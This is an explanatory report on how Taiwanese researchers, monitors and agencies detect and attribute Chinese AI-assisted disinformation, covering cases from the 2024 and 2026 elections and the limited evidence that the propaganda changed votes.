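# Taiwanese research on Chinese AI-generated disinformation, and Taiwan's own language models

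## Who studies Chinese disinformation in Taiwan, and how do they detect it?

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people. The People's Republic of China (PRC), ruled by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), claims the island as part of its territory, and PRC propagandists have tried for years to influence Taiwanese opinion, most intensely around elections. A loose network of Taiwanese non-profit groups, academics and government agencies tracks this propaganda. Since the campaign for the January 2024 presidential election, some of it has been made with generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. The Taiwanese government also funds its own large language model, TAIDE, a generative AI system that learns from large amounts of text and then continues or answers text. One reason for building it was that other models reproduce mainland Chinese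 wording and political positions.

Researchers can count propaganda fairly easily. How many people saw it is harder to establish, and whether it changed anyone's vote is harder still.

### Political background

The PRC government holds that there is one China, that Taiwan is part of it, and that Beijing is its only legal government. *From Taipei to Brussels*, a 2025 policy brief by Ferenczy and Lau for the Czech research group Sinopsis, cites a 2023 National Chengchi University survey in which only 1.2% of respondents wanted unification outright. A third wanted to keep the status quo indefinitely, and another 21.5% wanted to keep it while moving towards independence.

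The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which has held the presidency since 2016, stresses Taiwan's separateness from China. The Kuomintang (KMT), which ran Taiwan as a military dictatorship until democratisation began around 1990, is friendlier to Beijing. The Taiwan People's Party (TPP) is younger and smaller. Taiwanese call the three camps green, blue and white respectively, and the largest newspapers and broadcasters lean green or blue. For *Fabricating the Facts*, a Leiden University study, Schneider (2026) interviewed 16 Taiwanese practitioners. A fact-checker told him that DPP supporters vastly overestimate how many KMT supporters want unification, and that KMT supporters overestimate how many DPP supporters want independence. PRC-aligned accounts devote much of their activity to this quarrel. An analyst told Schneider that in most cases the KMT criticises something the DPP has done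 and the fake accounts then amplify the criticism.

Two events in 2018 made Chinese disinformation a public concern in Taiwan, not just a specialist one. In September, a typhoon stranded thousands of travellers, including Taiwanese, at Kansai airport in Japan. Stories spread that Chinese diplomats had rescued their citizens while Taiwan's office in Osaka abandoned its own. Su Chii-cherng, the head of that office, died by suicide amid the backlash, and the Taiwan FactCheck Center later found the rescue reports to be false. In November, the results of local elections and referendums dismayed many civic activists. Ferenczy and Lau report a belief that PRC manipulation influenced those results to some degree, but not a measurement of that influence.

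The government and activists responded to disinformation over the same period. *Taiwan Counters FIMI* (Yu, 2024) reports that the police set up their first disinformation unit in October 2018, and that the legislature passed the Anti-Infiltration Act, which bans foreign interference in Taiwan's democratic processes, on 31 December 2019. Several of the monitoring groups also date from 2019 or soon after.

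Most of their published work concerns the January 2024 election. Lai Ching-te of the DPP won the presidency with 40% of the vote, defeating Hou Yu-ih of the KMT and Ko Wen-je of the TPP. The DPP became the first party to win three terms in a row since direct presidential elections began in 1996, but it lost control of the legislature. The campaign focused more on wages, living costs and housing than on relations with China, and PRC-aligned accounts took up these domestic issues too.

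### The monitors

Specialists often prefer the term "foreign information manipulation and interference" (FIMI) to "disinformation". FIMI covers deliberate, coordinated and deceptive activity by a foreign actor to shape another country's public debate, whether or not each claim is false. It can include a network of fake accounts that spreads a true story, but not a Taiwanese citizen who sincerely repeats a false one.

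**Doublethink Lab**, a civil society organisation founded in 2019, researches PRC influence operations. Since 2020 it has run the Monitoring Hub, which pools the work of fact-checkers, researchers and other civic groups.

**Taiwan AI Labs** builds software that searches social media for accounts acting together. Its founder, Ethan Tu, used to manage AI development at Microsoft. He also founded PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board that the software now monitors.

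The Taiwan FactCheck Center checks individual claims and publishes the results. The Taiwan Information Environment Research Center (IORG), a think tank, uses language-processing software to track narratives across the Chinese-language internet, and sorts them by target country, subject and the emotion they exploit.

**Austin Wang**, a political scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, studies Taiwanese elections and exposes suspicious account networks. One of these networks uploaded AI-generated videos smearing the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen, days before the 2024 vote.

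**The National Security Bureau (NSB)**, Taiwan's main intelligence agency, uses databases and analytical tools to detect PRC activity and publishes totals. In October 2026 it told the legislature that it had detected more than 2.5 million controversial messages from China in nine months, about 48% more than a year before (Chew, 2026, *Tackling doubt and distrust*). The total doesn't measure how many Taiwanese read the messages.

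### Reading the platforms by hand

Doublethink Lab's approach relies heavily on human analysts. From 1 October 2023 to 31 January 2024 the Monitoring Hub observed social platforms every day, including the Taiwanese forums PTT and Dcard, Facebook, Instagram, and the Chinese services Weibo and Xiaohongshu. Ferenczy and Lau list four characteristics that the analysts looked for:

1. False information about the elections or current events.
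2. Narratives that match the PRC's information warfare against Taiwan.
3. Data suggesting that PRC actors, or people affiliated with them, helped to spread the material.
4. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which in practice means accounts that hide who runs them and act together.

The analysts treated foreign origin as a separate question. They examined the data to determine whether someone abroad had started or coordinated the activity, and whether the people involved had ties to PRC entities. The separation is sensible, because a campaign worker in Taipei with a few fake accounts could produce everything on the list except the third item. (Lau worked for Doublethink Lab when she co-wrote the brief, so this is an insider's description of the method.)

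One of Doublethink Lab's cases began in late September 2023, when news broke of a possible agreement to bring up to 100,000 Indian workers to Taiwan. Posts on Dcard and elsewhere claimed that 100,000 people would arrive at once and predicted that Taiwan would become a "sexual assault island". The lab saw PRC media, particularly a Fujian newspaper, reproduce the Taiwanese posts. It also found bot accounts replying to Radio Free Asia's coverage on X. They posed as Taiwanese but often wrote in Simplified Chinese, the standard script in the PRC, instead of the Traditional Chinese normally used in Taiwan. Within a month, there was a small street protest in Taipei.

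All four characteristics seem to be present here, but Ferenczy and Lau stress that it is difficult to attribute the online and offline activity to PRC actors. An analyst Schneider interviewed suspected Russia instead, because Russian outlets had spread the story quickly and using online accounts to bring local people out to protest is a familiar Russian technique. There is good evidence that people aligned with the PRC amplified a Taiwanese controversy, but it does not show that they started it.

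### Clustering accounts by software

Taiwan AI Labs starts with how accounts behave, not whether their posts are true. Its software sorts accounts that act together on Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and PTT into numbered clusters, which the company calls troll groups. Tu told a Columbia University panel in 2024 that the accounts "appeared together and disappeared together", according to the Taipei Times. The company then uses speech recognition and language software to sort the accounts' posts, including videos, into recurring stories. It compares those stories with the output of media it classes as Chinese state-affiliated, including the *People's Daily*, Haiwainet, Xinhua, the *Global Times* and China Central Television.

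Finally, the analysts label the tactics with DISARM, an open catalogue of manipulation techniques modelled on cybersecurity catalogues of hacking methods. Repeatedly posting the same comment under a news video is T0049, "Flooding the Information Space". Commenting early so that a platform's ranking system promotes the video is T0121, "Manipulate Platform Algorithm". Researchers in different countries can use the codes to compare cases. Because the codes describe only the technique, a Chinese ministry, a Taiwanese party and a marketing firm would all get the same code if they used the same one.

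Taiwan AI Labs published its results weekly during the campaign. Its *2024 Taiwan Presidential Election Information Manipulation AI Observation Report* (2024) for the week of 30 December 2023 to 6 January 2024 covers 1,271 news events and 2,232,393 comments. The company's software attributed 41,733 of the comments (1.87%) to 3,495 troll accounts, an average of about twelve comments per account.

Individual pages differed widely from the average. Troll groups left 20.92% of the comments on Tsai Ing-wen's Facebook page and 7.04% on Lai's, but 2.85% on Ko's and 1.76% on Hou's. Two groups, Facebook #61009 with 439 accounts and #61019 with 170, produced 81% of the troll comments on Tsai's page. A regular reader of that page would have seen troll comments constantly, while most Taiwanese social media users could have missed them. Without data on views, nobody can convert these shares of comments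 into shares of an audience.

The flag may miss operators who vary their wording and timing, and it may catch enthusiastic real people. TikTok #74034, the second most active troll group on that platform from September to December, consisted of three accounts. Nearly all their posts encouraged Ko and other politicians, and most went up around noon on weekdays. Three real supporters posting on their lunch breaks might produce much the same pattern.

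Taiwan AI Labs also reported that messages from accounts operating through #61009 and #61019 closely resembled Chinese state media, with similarity scores of 42.6% and 37.2%. The company gives no comparison score for ordinary Taiwanese commenters who dislike the DPP, so readers cannot tell whether 42.6% is unusually high. Anyone who thinks that a vote for Lai is a vote for war will sound somewhat like Chinese state media. The groups' messages also varied. The most common theme of #61019 that week was an attack on the DPP (23.3%), but the same group also accused the KMT of scams (9.1%) and posted "Choose the right person and walk the right path, go Taiwan team!" (7.4%), which reads like support for the DPP.

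### Why coordination is not attribution

Attribution means finding that a particular actor, such as a Chinese state body, is behind an operation. When Taiwan AI Labs identifies a troll group, it is making a weaker finding, because the label doesn't specify who runs the accounts. The company's figures on coordinated link-sharing between September and December 2023 clearly show this difference.

| Facebook group | Accounts | Posts and videos shared | Share of all coordinated sharing | Main content |
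|---|---|---|---|---|
| #61007 | 575 | 242 | 22% | Criticism of the CCP |
| #61640 | 22 | 177 | 16% | Criticism of Lai over alleged illegal building, and of the DPP over free speech |
| #61352 | 30 | 71 | 6% | Criticism of Israel and the United States |

The group that shared the most links was hostile to the Chinese government. New Tang Dynasty Television was among the top sources of shared content across all groups. It is an outlet of the anti-CCP religious movement Falun Gong, which Schneider names as a frequent source of disinformation in Taiwan. Taiwan AI Labs also found fake accounts that used a national alert from the defence ministry to promote the government and the ruling party. The software therefore detects coordination on several sides of Taiwanese politics, which suggests that it is even-handed but also means that the 1.87% is not a measure of Chinese propaganda.

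At the Columbia panel, Tu said that China could be identified as the source of the troll activity because the troll accounts echoed the narratives of Chinese state-affiliated media. But Chinese media can also repeat claims that began in Taiwan. On 2 January 2024, legislators from the opposition KMT held a press conference about DPP members who owned shares in Medigen, the maker of Taiwan's domestic COVID-19 vaccine. Troll groups on PTT took up the story, and Chinese state media followed on 3 January. The wording matched because the Chinese outlets were repeating the KMT. A comparison of texts that ignores dates could not distinguish this episode from an operation scripted by Beijing.

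Timing and language provide better clues. An analyst told Schneider that when a set of influencers repeats a state media story within two minutes of its release, the timing is hard to explain as chance. Errors left over from converting Simplified characters to Traditional suggest that an author wrote for mainland readers first or used mainland software. Posting during office hours is another popular clue. Taiwan AI Labs observed that PTT #60004, a group of 156 accounts, posted mainly from nine to five, Monday to Friday. This pattern suggests paid work, but Taiwan and China share a time zone, so it cannot distinguish a propaganda office in Fujian from a public relations firm in Taipei.

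Even good evidence that a post came from China doesn't establish who ordered it. Schneider's interviewees described influencers who address Taiwanese but earn money from Chinese nationalist audiences by saying what those audiences like to hear. The CCP may pay some of them directly, while others may just want the income from their audiences. Police have the more basic problem of determining whether election disinformation came from China at all. Chew reports that Kuo Shih-chieh, deputy head of Taiwan's National Police Agency, said at a briefing in November 2026 that this was hard because the people behind it use virtual private networks to hide their location.

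Many fact-checkers don't say who is behind a false claim. They told Schneider that naming a culprit inflames partisan feeling and can make a correction backfire, so they assess only the claim itself. National security analysts think the public needs to know about the threat. Both positions are defensible, but they produce different kinds of evidence. Fact-checkers' archives record false claims and contain little about who paid for them.

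### Money and party ties

Schneider found that, in Taiwan's polarised politics, fact-checking groups and Doublethink Lab have all faced accusations of secretly serving a party, and that some receive abusive messages almost daily. Complaints come from green (DPP), blue (KMT) and white (TPP) supporters, depending on whose claim has just failed a check, but the most common accusation is pro-DPP bias. In one case, right-wing activists protested at a fact-checking organisation's office on behalf of the KMT politician Han Kuo-yu.

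The groups usually reply by pointing to their openness and their distance from the state. Billion Lee, co-founder of the fact-checking group Cofacts, said in the International Forum for Democratic Studies' *Forum Q&A* (2024) that Cofacts takes no government money and publishes its code and data. Tu said in the same interview that Taiwan AI Labs began as a non-profit, open-source project. The analysts Schneider met all agreed that sincere pro-China opinions have a place in a democracy, and that their objection is to covert manipulation.

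Schneider writes that this independent sector draws on donations, private grants and foreign aid, and that it has been damaged by recent cuts in US aid and by political pressure on companies such as Meta to end their support. Yu, writing for IORG, wants the Taiwanese state to set up independent funding structures for this work without controlling or directly coordinating it. He also urges officials and parties to stop making unsubstantiated accusations of foreign manipulation and to keep the subject out of party competition. The NSB's position is awkward because it is a presidential-level agency that reports on attacks against the president's own party.

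Doublethink Lab has the most visible party connection. The International Forum for Democratic Studies names Puma Shen, a criminologist, as one of the lab's founders. He was its chairperson in March 2023, according to *Puma Shen Bio* (2023), published by USCC, a US congressional advisory commission on China. The DPP put Shen second on its party list for the 2024 legislative election, and Taipei Times' *DPP unveils legislator-at-large list, with Kuma Academy’s Puma Shen* still described him as the lab's chairman. He took his seat on 1 February 2024. INPAT's *Puma Shen* lists the chairmanship under work experience without an end date, so it is unclear when he left.

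China sanctioned Shen in 2024, along with Kuma Academy, a civil defence organisation he also co-founded. The DPP nominated him for mayor of Taipei in May 2026 (Taipei Times, 2026). He lost to the KMT incumbent, Chiang Wan-an, on 28 November (The Straits Times, *Taipei mayor re-elected in tight race; opponent Puma Shen concedes defeat*, 2026).

In late 2023, Doublethink Lab was monitoring attacks on the DPP while the lab's own chairman was a DPP candidate. This overlap matters more for the research than the mayoral race does. It is a reason for more care with the lab's judgement calls, such as whether a story that hurts the DPP also matches a PRC narrative. It does not make the lab's evidence wrong, and anyone can check some of that evidence, such as whether a supposedly Taiwanese account writes in Simplified characters.

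## What AI-generated material have they found since the 2024 campaign?

### The "Secret History" of Tsai Ing-wen

In December 2023, a few weeks before the presidential election, an e-book called *The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen* appeared online. The 100,000-word book mixed facts with rumours about the outgoing president, and alleged that she was corrupt and owed her power to sexual promiscuity. Its author, who used the pen name Lin Leshu, remains unidentified, according to Ferenczy and Lau's summary of Doublethink Lab's research.

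Tsai wasn't running again, so the book's promoters were probably trying to hurt her party by damaging her reputation. People downloaded the book more than 27,000 times. Influencers and private individuals received messages about it, and its contents appeared on forums and little-known news sites.

The book, 100,000 words of gossip about a politician, was too long for most voters to read, but it also served as a script for AI-generated videos. More than 20 versions appeared, mainly on YouTube and TikTok, in which virtual presenters with synthetic voices reported the book's contents like newsreaders. The makers used CapCut, a video-editing app from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Once they had the text, they could make versions in other languages with little extra work, and they made at least one in Cantonese.

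Taiwan AI Labs found that most of the YouTube accounts were created between 5 and 8 January 2024 and had uploaded only "Secret History" videos. Austin Wang exposed the accounts on the morning of 9 January, four days before the vote, and they and their videos have since disappeared. *Seeing is not believing (part II)*, Li's (2024) analysis for the Taiwan FactCheck Center, describes fake accounts that shared AI videos first and left identical comments under the posts. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau, a law enforcement agency, found that several Facebook pages then boosted the videos, including some pages run by people in Cambodia and Myanmar. The videos then reached local Taiwanese groups about entertainment, religion and community affairs.

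The videos were almost certainly made with AI, but nobody has shown that AI wrote the book. Taiwan AI Labs called the videos only "suspected" AI-generated in the week of the exposure, though Li does not qualify the claim, nor do Ferenczy and Lau. A virtual presenter is also easy to recognise.

The evidence for Chinese involvement is good but incomplete. Ferenczy and Lau point to errors throughout the book from converting Simplified characters to Traditional, and to coordinated bot activity on Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok. A mainland author could have made the errors, but so could a mainland emigrant with a grudge against the DPP. The use of CapCut adds almost no evidence, since people all over the world edit videos with it. Chinese state media usually help to spread such stories but did not visibly promote this one, so a method that looks for echoes of the *People's Daily* would have found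 little.

Better evidence came from outside Taiwan. Jao (2026) reports in *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, tied the AI newsreaders to Spamouflage, a long-running network of fake accounts also called Dragonbridge. Jao describes it as the CCP's largest. Google, which owns YouTube and can see account data that outside researchers can't, also documented the campaign. These findings make it likely that a pro-Beijing network distributed the videos, but they don't show who wrote the book or whether the author and the distributors worked together from the start.

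### The other fakes of the 2024 campaign

The "Secret History" videos were unusual for the campaign. *Seeing is not believing* (Li, December 2023) reported that AI-made fakes about the election were still relatively few. Most misleading pictures and videos were cheap fakes, which rely on ordinary editing or a false caption. Some showed photoshopped official documents, and others showed real documents that had little to do with the claim. One video that supposedly showed rigged vote counting had circulated in earlier elections and came back with a slightly altered story.

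The Taiwan FactCheck Center found several cases of probable or certain AI use, with more in the last month before the vote. Jerry Yu, a senior analyst at Doublethink Lab, also called December a turning point in China's campaign, according to Taiwan News.

| Fake | What it appeared to show | Was AI used? | Who was behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ko Wen-je audio, August 2023 | Ko claims that Lai's team paid people 800 dollars each to welcome him in the United States | Most likely, according to the Investigation Bureau | Unknown; it reached media outlets by email |
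| Lai video, November 2023 | Lai praises a proposed KMT–TPP alliance | Possibly, for the voice | Unknown; an obscure YouTube account posted it |
| Xi Jinping video, December 2023 | Xi tells Taiwanese voters to cherish their votes | Most likely, for the face and lips | Unknown; one of the first accounts to post it regularly mocked Xi |
| "Immoral Lai" audio, last month of the campaign | Lai insults himself and says the DPP is full of scandals | Yes, according to forensic experts | Unknown |
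| Rob Wittman video, late December 2023 | The US congressman endorses Lai and his running mate | Yes, for the voice | Unknown; probably first posted by a private TikTok account |
| Lai "mistresses" video, last weeks of the campaign | A presenter says that Lai has secret children | Yes, for the presenter | Unknown; 101 fake accounts promoted it |

The November video of Lai may combine ordinary editing with AI. Lai had said that the KMT and TPP did not represent mainstream opinion in Taiwan, but the forger cut segments from the footage so that he appeared to say the opposite. His lips didn't match the words, a sign of crude work, but the voice was fairly close to his. Experts told the FactCheck Center that someone could have made or altered the voice with AI, but did not confirm that anyone had.

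The fake Xi video was in Simplified Chinese and on a Chinese-owned platform, but it may have started with one of Xi's critics, which shows why attribution requires caution. It used footage of a 2018 meeting at which Xi discussed talent and innovation and didn't mention Taiwan. A thin line across his forehead and odd edges around his face revealed the alteration. Li thinks the video began as a joke at Xi's expense, because an early poster had labelled it with a Chinese internet insult for him. Other users then claimed in captions that Xi supported the KMT and TPP candidates.

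The purpose of the Wittman video is harder to determine. Its maker took a 2022 interview in which the congressman called for more sanctions on Russia and dubbed in an endorsement of the DPP ticket. Few Taiwanese know Wittman's voice well enough to notice the dubbing. Facebook users shared the video with the comment that the United States had taken sides in the election for the first time. A DPP supporter might have made it to impress voters, or an opponent might have made it to suggest that Washington was interfering, and the content alone isn't enough to tell.

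The video about Lai's supposed mistresses, which recycled a decade-old rumour, most resembles the "Secret History" in form. Of the 101 accounts that posted, shared or commented on it, 98 had published their first posts between September and December 2022. They had published almost nothing else, and had copied their profile pictures from celebrities and other users. Whoever ran them had apparently stockpiled them a year or more before using them against Lai. This is good evidence of an organised operation, but Li does not attribute it to China.

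The FactCheck Center also tested AI software that anyone could get online and found that a user could make a decent-looking film in under thirty minutes.

### The National Security Bureau's count

By 2026 the official numbers were much larger. The NSB's nine-month total rose 48% to more than 2.5 million disputed messages, which implies roughly 1.7 million for the same months of 2025. SETN's *中共操認知戰介選！國安局示警* (2026) reports that Facebook's share of the total rose to nearly 70% and that the share from Threads, Meta's text-based platform, doubled.

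According to Reuters' *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of elections* (2026), the bureau also thinks that state media introduce stories, which are then amplified by troll networks and public relations firms. They use content farms (websites that mass-produce low-quality articles), AI-generated videos, fake accounts and coordinated comments.

AI is thus one of several tools behind the 2.5 million messages, so the total is not a count of AI propaganda. A network that pastes one human-written comment under a thousand posts could add a thousand messages to the total. Better detection or closer monitoring of Facebook could also account for some of the rise.

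### AI videos in the 2026 local elections

The clearest AI-made material of 2026 is video. *中國疑大舉介入台灣選舉！《路透》揭2700可疑帳號、AI影片鎖定沈伯* (曾, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Taiwanese officials told Meta in November about some 260 accounts that had posted more than 2,150 AI-generated videos. The videos had drawn about 2.35 million interactions, such as comments and shares. Most attacked DPP politicians and policies. Some accused Puma Shen, the party's candidate for mayor of Taipei, of bullying people as a student, which he denied.

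BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, and the Taiwanese investigative outlet The Reporter examined a similar set. 洪 (2026), in *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣*, reports for the news site Newtalk that they found more than 500 fake videos against the DPP from the previous year. Most carried the watermark "noxparable" or came from accounts of that name, which had been active since May 2025. Some of the 500 may also be among the government's 2,150, so the two figures shouldn't be added together.

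The videos varied widely in how deceptive they were. Viewers would probably take some as mockery, such as one that put Lai in a McDonald's uniform and another that made Tsai dance to pop music. Others repeated false claims that Lai held a US green card and would abandon Taiwan in a war, or that Tsai had faked her doctorate from the London School of Economics, which the university had confirmed as genuine in 2019. The most widely shared video put Shen's face on a man taking drugs. Shen denied it and took legal action. Radio Free Asia's *台北市长选举热战 查核组织揭AI深伪影片* (2026) reports that Taiwanese fact-checkers used forensic analysis to confirm that the video was a deepfake.

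The material portrayed some KMT candidates, such as Ko Chih-en, more favorably. One invented scene showed her fighting Shen in a classroom.

The investigators had several reasons to suspect China. Some accounts that spread the videos were linked to Borderless, a Chinese company the NSB had previously accused of waging information warfare against Taiwan. Many accounts that claimed to be in Taiwan used some Simplified characters, and most gave their location as mainland China or Hong Kong. They also posted mainly during office hours, but this is weak evidence because Taiwan and China share a time zone.

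The company link is the most useful of these clues because it leads to an organisation that investigators can examine, but it covers only some of the accounts that spread the videos. A Taiwanese hobbyist could have made a few of the parodies and a Chinese network could then have spread them, much as other users repurposed the Xi video in 2023. Together, the clues make it likely that Chinese actors were involved in distributing the videos, but it is less certain who made each one.

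### AI-written text

Text gives researchers far fewer clues than video, which can have mismatched lips or a blurred background. The best evidence so far is part of an AI prompt accidentally left in an article that a Chinese content farm published early in 2026. The instructions were to rewrite the text in Traditional Chinese for Taiwanese readers, in no more than 500 words, and to keep the history accurate. Someone deleted the line within two minutes, but Austin Wang's team found it in the page's editing history.

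Jao argues that the prompt is evidence of an effort aimed specifically at Taiwan, not just at anyone who reads Traditional Chinese. That seems right, because the prompt names the audience. It is also unusually direct evidence of AI use, which researchers otherwise have to infer from style. But it doesn't show who wrote the prompt, how many of the site's other articles came from a model, or whether this article was false. The prompt's request for historical accuracy is odd for disinformation, but FIMI need not be false.

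AI companies can detect this use more easily because they can see what their users type. Jao cites OpenAI reports from February and June 2026 on covert campaigns that used ChatGPT to write content and plan strategy. The campaigns targeted the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and policy debates in the United States. The reports make it more plausible that operators also use language models against Taiwan, but they are not evidence about any particular Taiwanese account.

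Two claims from the last days of the 2026 campaign need more caution. Taiwanese security officials said that Beijing had set up content farms and Facebook pages, such as "WeTalk", that automatically reposted articles from pro-China media. They said the operators also published columns under the names of dozens of well-known Taiwanese scholars without permission. SETN's *北京介選又出招！設內容農場、臉書粉專 冒用台灣學者名義發文* (2026) reports that the operators combined AI with fake accounts to make the material look more popular. But automatic reposting needs only a simple script, and people could have written the columns, so the officials' account is better evidence of impersonation than of AI authorship.

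The other claim is about personas, which are fake social media users with invented identities. The New York Times, citing research at Vanderbilt University, reported that China was allegedly using AI-generated personas to promote pro-Beijing narratives before the local elections, according to Webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026). If the research holds up, besides making videos, AI is helping to supply the fake Taiwanese users who share them. Records of a model writing an account's posts would be much stronger evidence for this than an AI-generated profile picture.

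### Coordinated accounts

Many of the other recent finds involve fake or suspicious accounts with no demonstrated use of AI. In 2025, Taiwan held recall votes against legislators whom NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, describes as pro-China. Doublethink Lab found 51 China-linked accounts that posed as Taiwanese women on dating sites. In 91 posts, they repeated the slogan "I am Taiwanese, and I oppose pan-green" (green is the DPP's colour), which they could have done by copying and pasting.

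Meta's report of March 2026 contains one of the firmest attributions to China. It describes a network whose operators were in China and used proxy servers to appear to be in Taiwan. They ran several Facebook pages that praised Beijing's positions and criticised the DPP, and spent about $15,000 on advertising, paid for in Hong Kong, Chinese and Taiwanese currency. Jao writes that people apparently coordinated the network by hand. The leaked prompt, by contrast, is clear proof that AI was used, but no operator has been named.

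The largest group of accounts became public eight days before the 2026 vote. Reuters' *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026), which draws on three officials and internal government reports, says that Taiwan had flagged nearly 2,700 suspicious Threads accounts. Almost all were less than four months old, and they appeared to have been created in batches. They had similar Chinese names with different numbers attached. One government report sorted 2,400 of them into 27 groups. Of those 2,400, 74% listed China as their location, about 25% gave none and 1% listed Russia. The report concluded that Chinese or Russian operators had probably created them to influence the elections.

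An official told Reuters that some of these accounts had first posed as ordinary Taiwanese and posted about everyday topics such as fortune-telling. They later criticised the government, attacked candidates or said they were so disappointed in the ruling party that they wouldn't vote. SETN's *抓到！中國出手介選／中、俄逾兩千帳號滲透 國安揪網軍操縱輿論痕跡* (2026) reports similar behaviour by more than 2,000 accounts, some of which posed as DPP supporters or as fortune-tellers with tarot predictions about the election. Their long political posts seemed to follow a schedule. A language model could help with all this, but a few paid writers with ordinary scheduling software could also do it.

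Meta confirmed that it had removed the accounts and said that its systems had already disabled many of them. But its spokesperson disputed an important part of the officials' account, saying the accounts were low-quality fakes that had posted nothing about the election and mostly had no followers. Perhaps the officials were describing a few active accounts and Meta the idle majority. Since Meta said that none had posted about the election, this is possible only if the active accounts were not in the batch it removed. The government wants to show that China is interfering, while Meta would prefer that its platform not look like a place where interference works. Without the list of accounts and their posts, outsiders can't tell who is right. Beijing did not comment on the allegations, according to The News International's *Taiwan flags 2,700 China-linked Threads accounts ahead of Nov. 28 elections*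 (2026).

Doublethink Lab published its own findings on Threads in the week after the vote. CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026) reports that the accounts mostly criticised the DPP, and that posts from 100 of them attracted more than 25 million views. Those 100 don't match Meta's description of accounts with almost no followers and no political content. The lab says only that the accounts are "suspected" of links to China, and given its ties to the DPP, the evidence for those links deserves close scrutiny. Neither the suspected links nor the view count depends on AI having written the posts.

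Some of the activity just before the vote has not been attributed to anyone. SETN's *資訊界人士：選前社群異常 上百帳號同秒按讚* (2026) reports that an experienced member of Taiwan's IT industry found nearly 300 Threads accounts that took part in about 200 sets of coordinated reposts during the final week. The accounts published more than 1,100 posts, and in some cases over a hundred accounts liked something in the same second. In the last two days before the vote, a new story about "invisible ink" cast doubt on the coming result. The simultaneous likes suggest automation, but automated liking long predates generative AI, and domestic campaigners can buy it as easily as a foreign government can.

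## Did the AI-generated propaganda work?

A propaganda campaign can produce thousands of videos that nobody watches, or reach millions of people without changing their minds. It helps to keep five measures apart:

1. Items produced: how many posts, videos or comments the campaign made.
2. People reached: how many people saw them. Researchers usually have only view counts, and one person can account for many views.
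3. Engagement: how often people liked, shared or commented. Fake accounts can inflate this number.
4. Changed beliefs, including opinions of a candidate and trust in elections.
5. Changed votes, including decisions to stay at home.

Platforms can count views and engagement, but measuring effects on beliefs and votes requires surveys or experiments, which are much rarer. The NSB's total of 2.5 million messages and the 1.87% of comments that Taiwan AI Labs attributed to troll accounts measure how much material was produced, so neither is evidence of persuasion.

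### Evidence that the effect was small in 2024

Google, which owns YouTube, has the best data on the "Secret History" videos. Butler (2024) reports in *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024* that the Dragonbridge network (also called Spamouflage) posted thousands of videos and comments about the book in the days before the vote. The posts had "practically no engagement from organic users", meaning real people outside the network. This was the largest campaign using generative AI that Google had seen from Dragonbridge.

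The network had drawn little engagement before that. In 2023, Google disabled over 57,000 of the network's YouTube channels, 80% of which had no subscribers. Of the more than 900,000 videos that Google suspended, over 65% had fewer than 100 views. Almost all the likes and comments on the videos came from other Dragonbridge accounts. Most of the videos were filler without a political message, so the 2023 figures don't describe the Taiwan videos in particular.

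Google measured items, views and engagement, but only on its own services. Dragonbridge also promoted the book on X, Reddit, Instagram, Facebook and Medium, where Google can't measure the audience. Google has an interest in reporting that the propaganda on YouTube failed.

Martin Wendiggensen, a doctoral candidate at Johns Hopkins University, collected tens of thousands of hours of YouTube and television footage, along with hundreds of thousands of news articles, blog posts and social media items. He analysed them with AI software that can process text, sound and images together. In *The Real AI Race*, a 2024 conference talk, he concluded that there was little AI-made content and that it received no engagement and had no impact.

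He thought ordinary media ownership mattered more. Before the election, Taiwanese billionaires who earn most of their money in China had bought or set up local news outlets. The outlets had millions of viewers and favoured the KMT and the TPP, which together then took control of the legislature.

Wendiggensen measured content and engagement, not beliefs or votes. These measures may be enough to judge whether the AI material worked, because a video that nobody watches can't persuade anyone. They don't show whether the billionaires' outlets changed people's minds, since many of their viewers may have chosen a KMT-friendly channel because they already supported the KMT.

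Other observers reached similar conclusions. In *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests*, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) judged that the operations it tracked probably had a minimal impact on the integrity of the results. Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* describes a surge of AI content that failed to sway voters. Microsoft also reports that on election day the network posted suspected AI audio of Foxconn owner Terry Gou endorsing a candidate. Gou had left the race in November and had made no such endorsement, and YouTube removed the clip before it reached a wider audience. But Google, ASPI and Microsoft were all looking largely at the same network, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

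### A limit on the e-book's effect

The e-book was downloaded 27,000 times. If each download had gone to a different voter, and all of those voters had switched from Lai to the runner-up, Hou, the gap would have shrunk by 54,000 votes, because each switch takes one vote from Lai and gives one to Hou. Lai won by about 915,000 votes, so even on these very generous assumptions, the downloads would have closed only 6% of the gap. Changing the winner would have taken about 458,000 switches, or 17 times the number of downloads.

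This limit applies only to people who downloaded the book. Others heard its stories from videos, forum posts or friends, and nobody has a comparable count for them. The calculation also leaves out any effect on trust in democracy or on the legislative races, where far fewer votes can decide a district.

The propaganda may have affected the vote even though Lai won. Without it, he might have won by a larger margin, or by a smaller one if the attacks annoyed some voters into supporting him. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who saw the material with similar people who didn't.

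### Trust in democracy

Doublethink Lab was more cautious than Google about the 2024 result. At a press conference six days after the vote, its analysts said they found it hard to separate manipulation from genuine public opinion, according to Taiwan News. That left open how much influence China had had, since it is hard to measure how fake opinions changed real ones without being able to tell them apart.

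In *How Taiwan Should Combat China's Information War* (2024), Tim Niven, the lab's research lead, argues that a single election is a poor test because defeating the DPP is only one of the CCP's aims. The others are to make Chinese rule attractive, to make resistance seem futile and to erode trust in Taiwan's democracy. A campaign could advance these other aims for years even if the DPP kept winning elections. Niven says the method is a steady supply of small stories that support a broad belief. A hundred stories about corrupt officials, for example, may convince people that the government is inherently corrupt.

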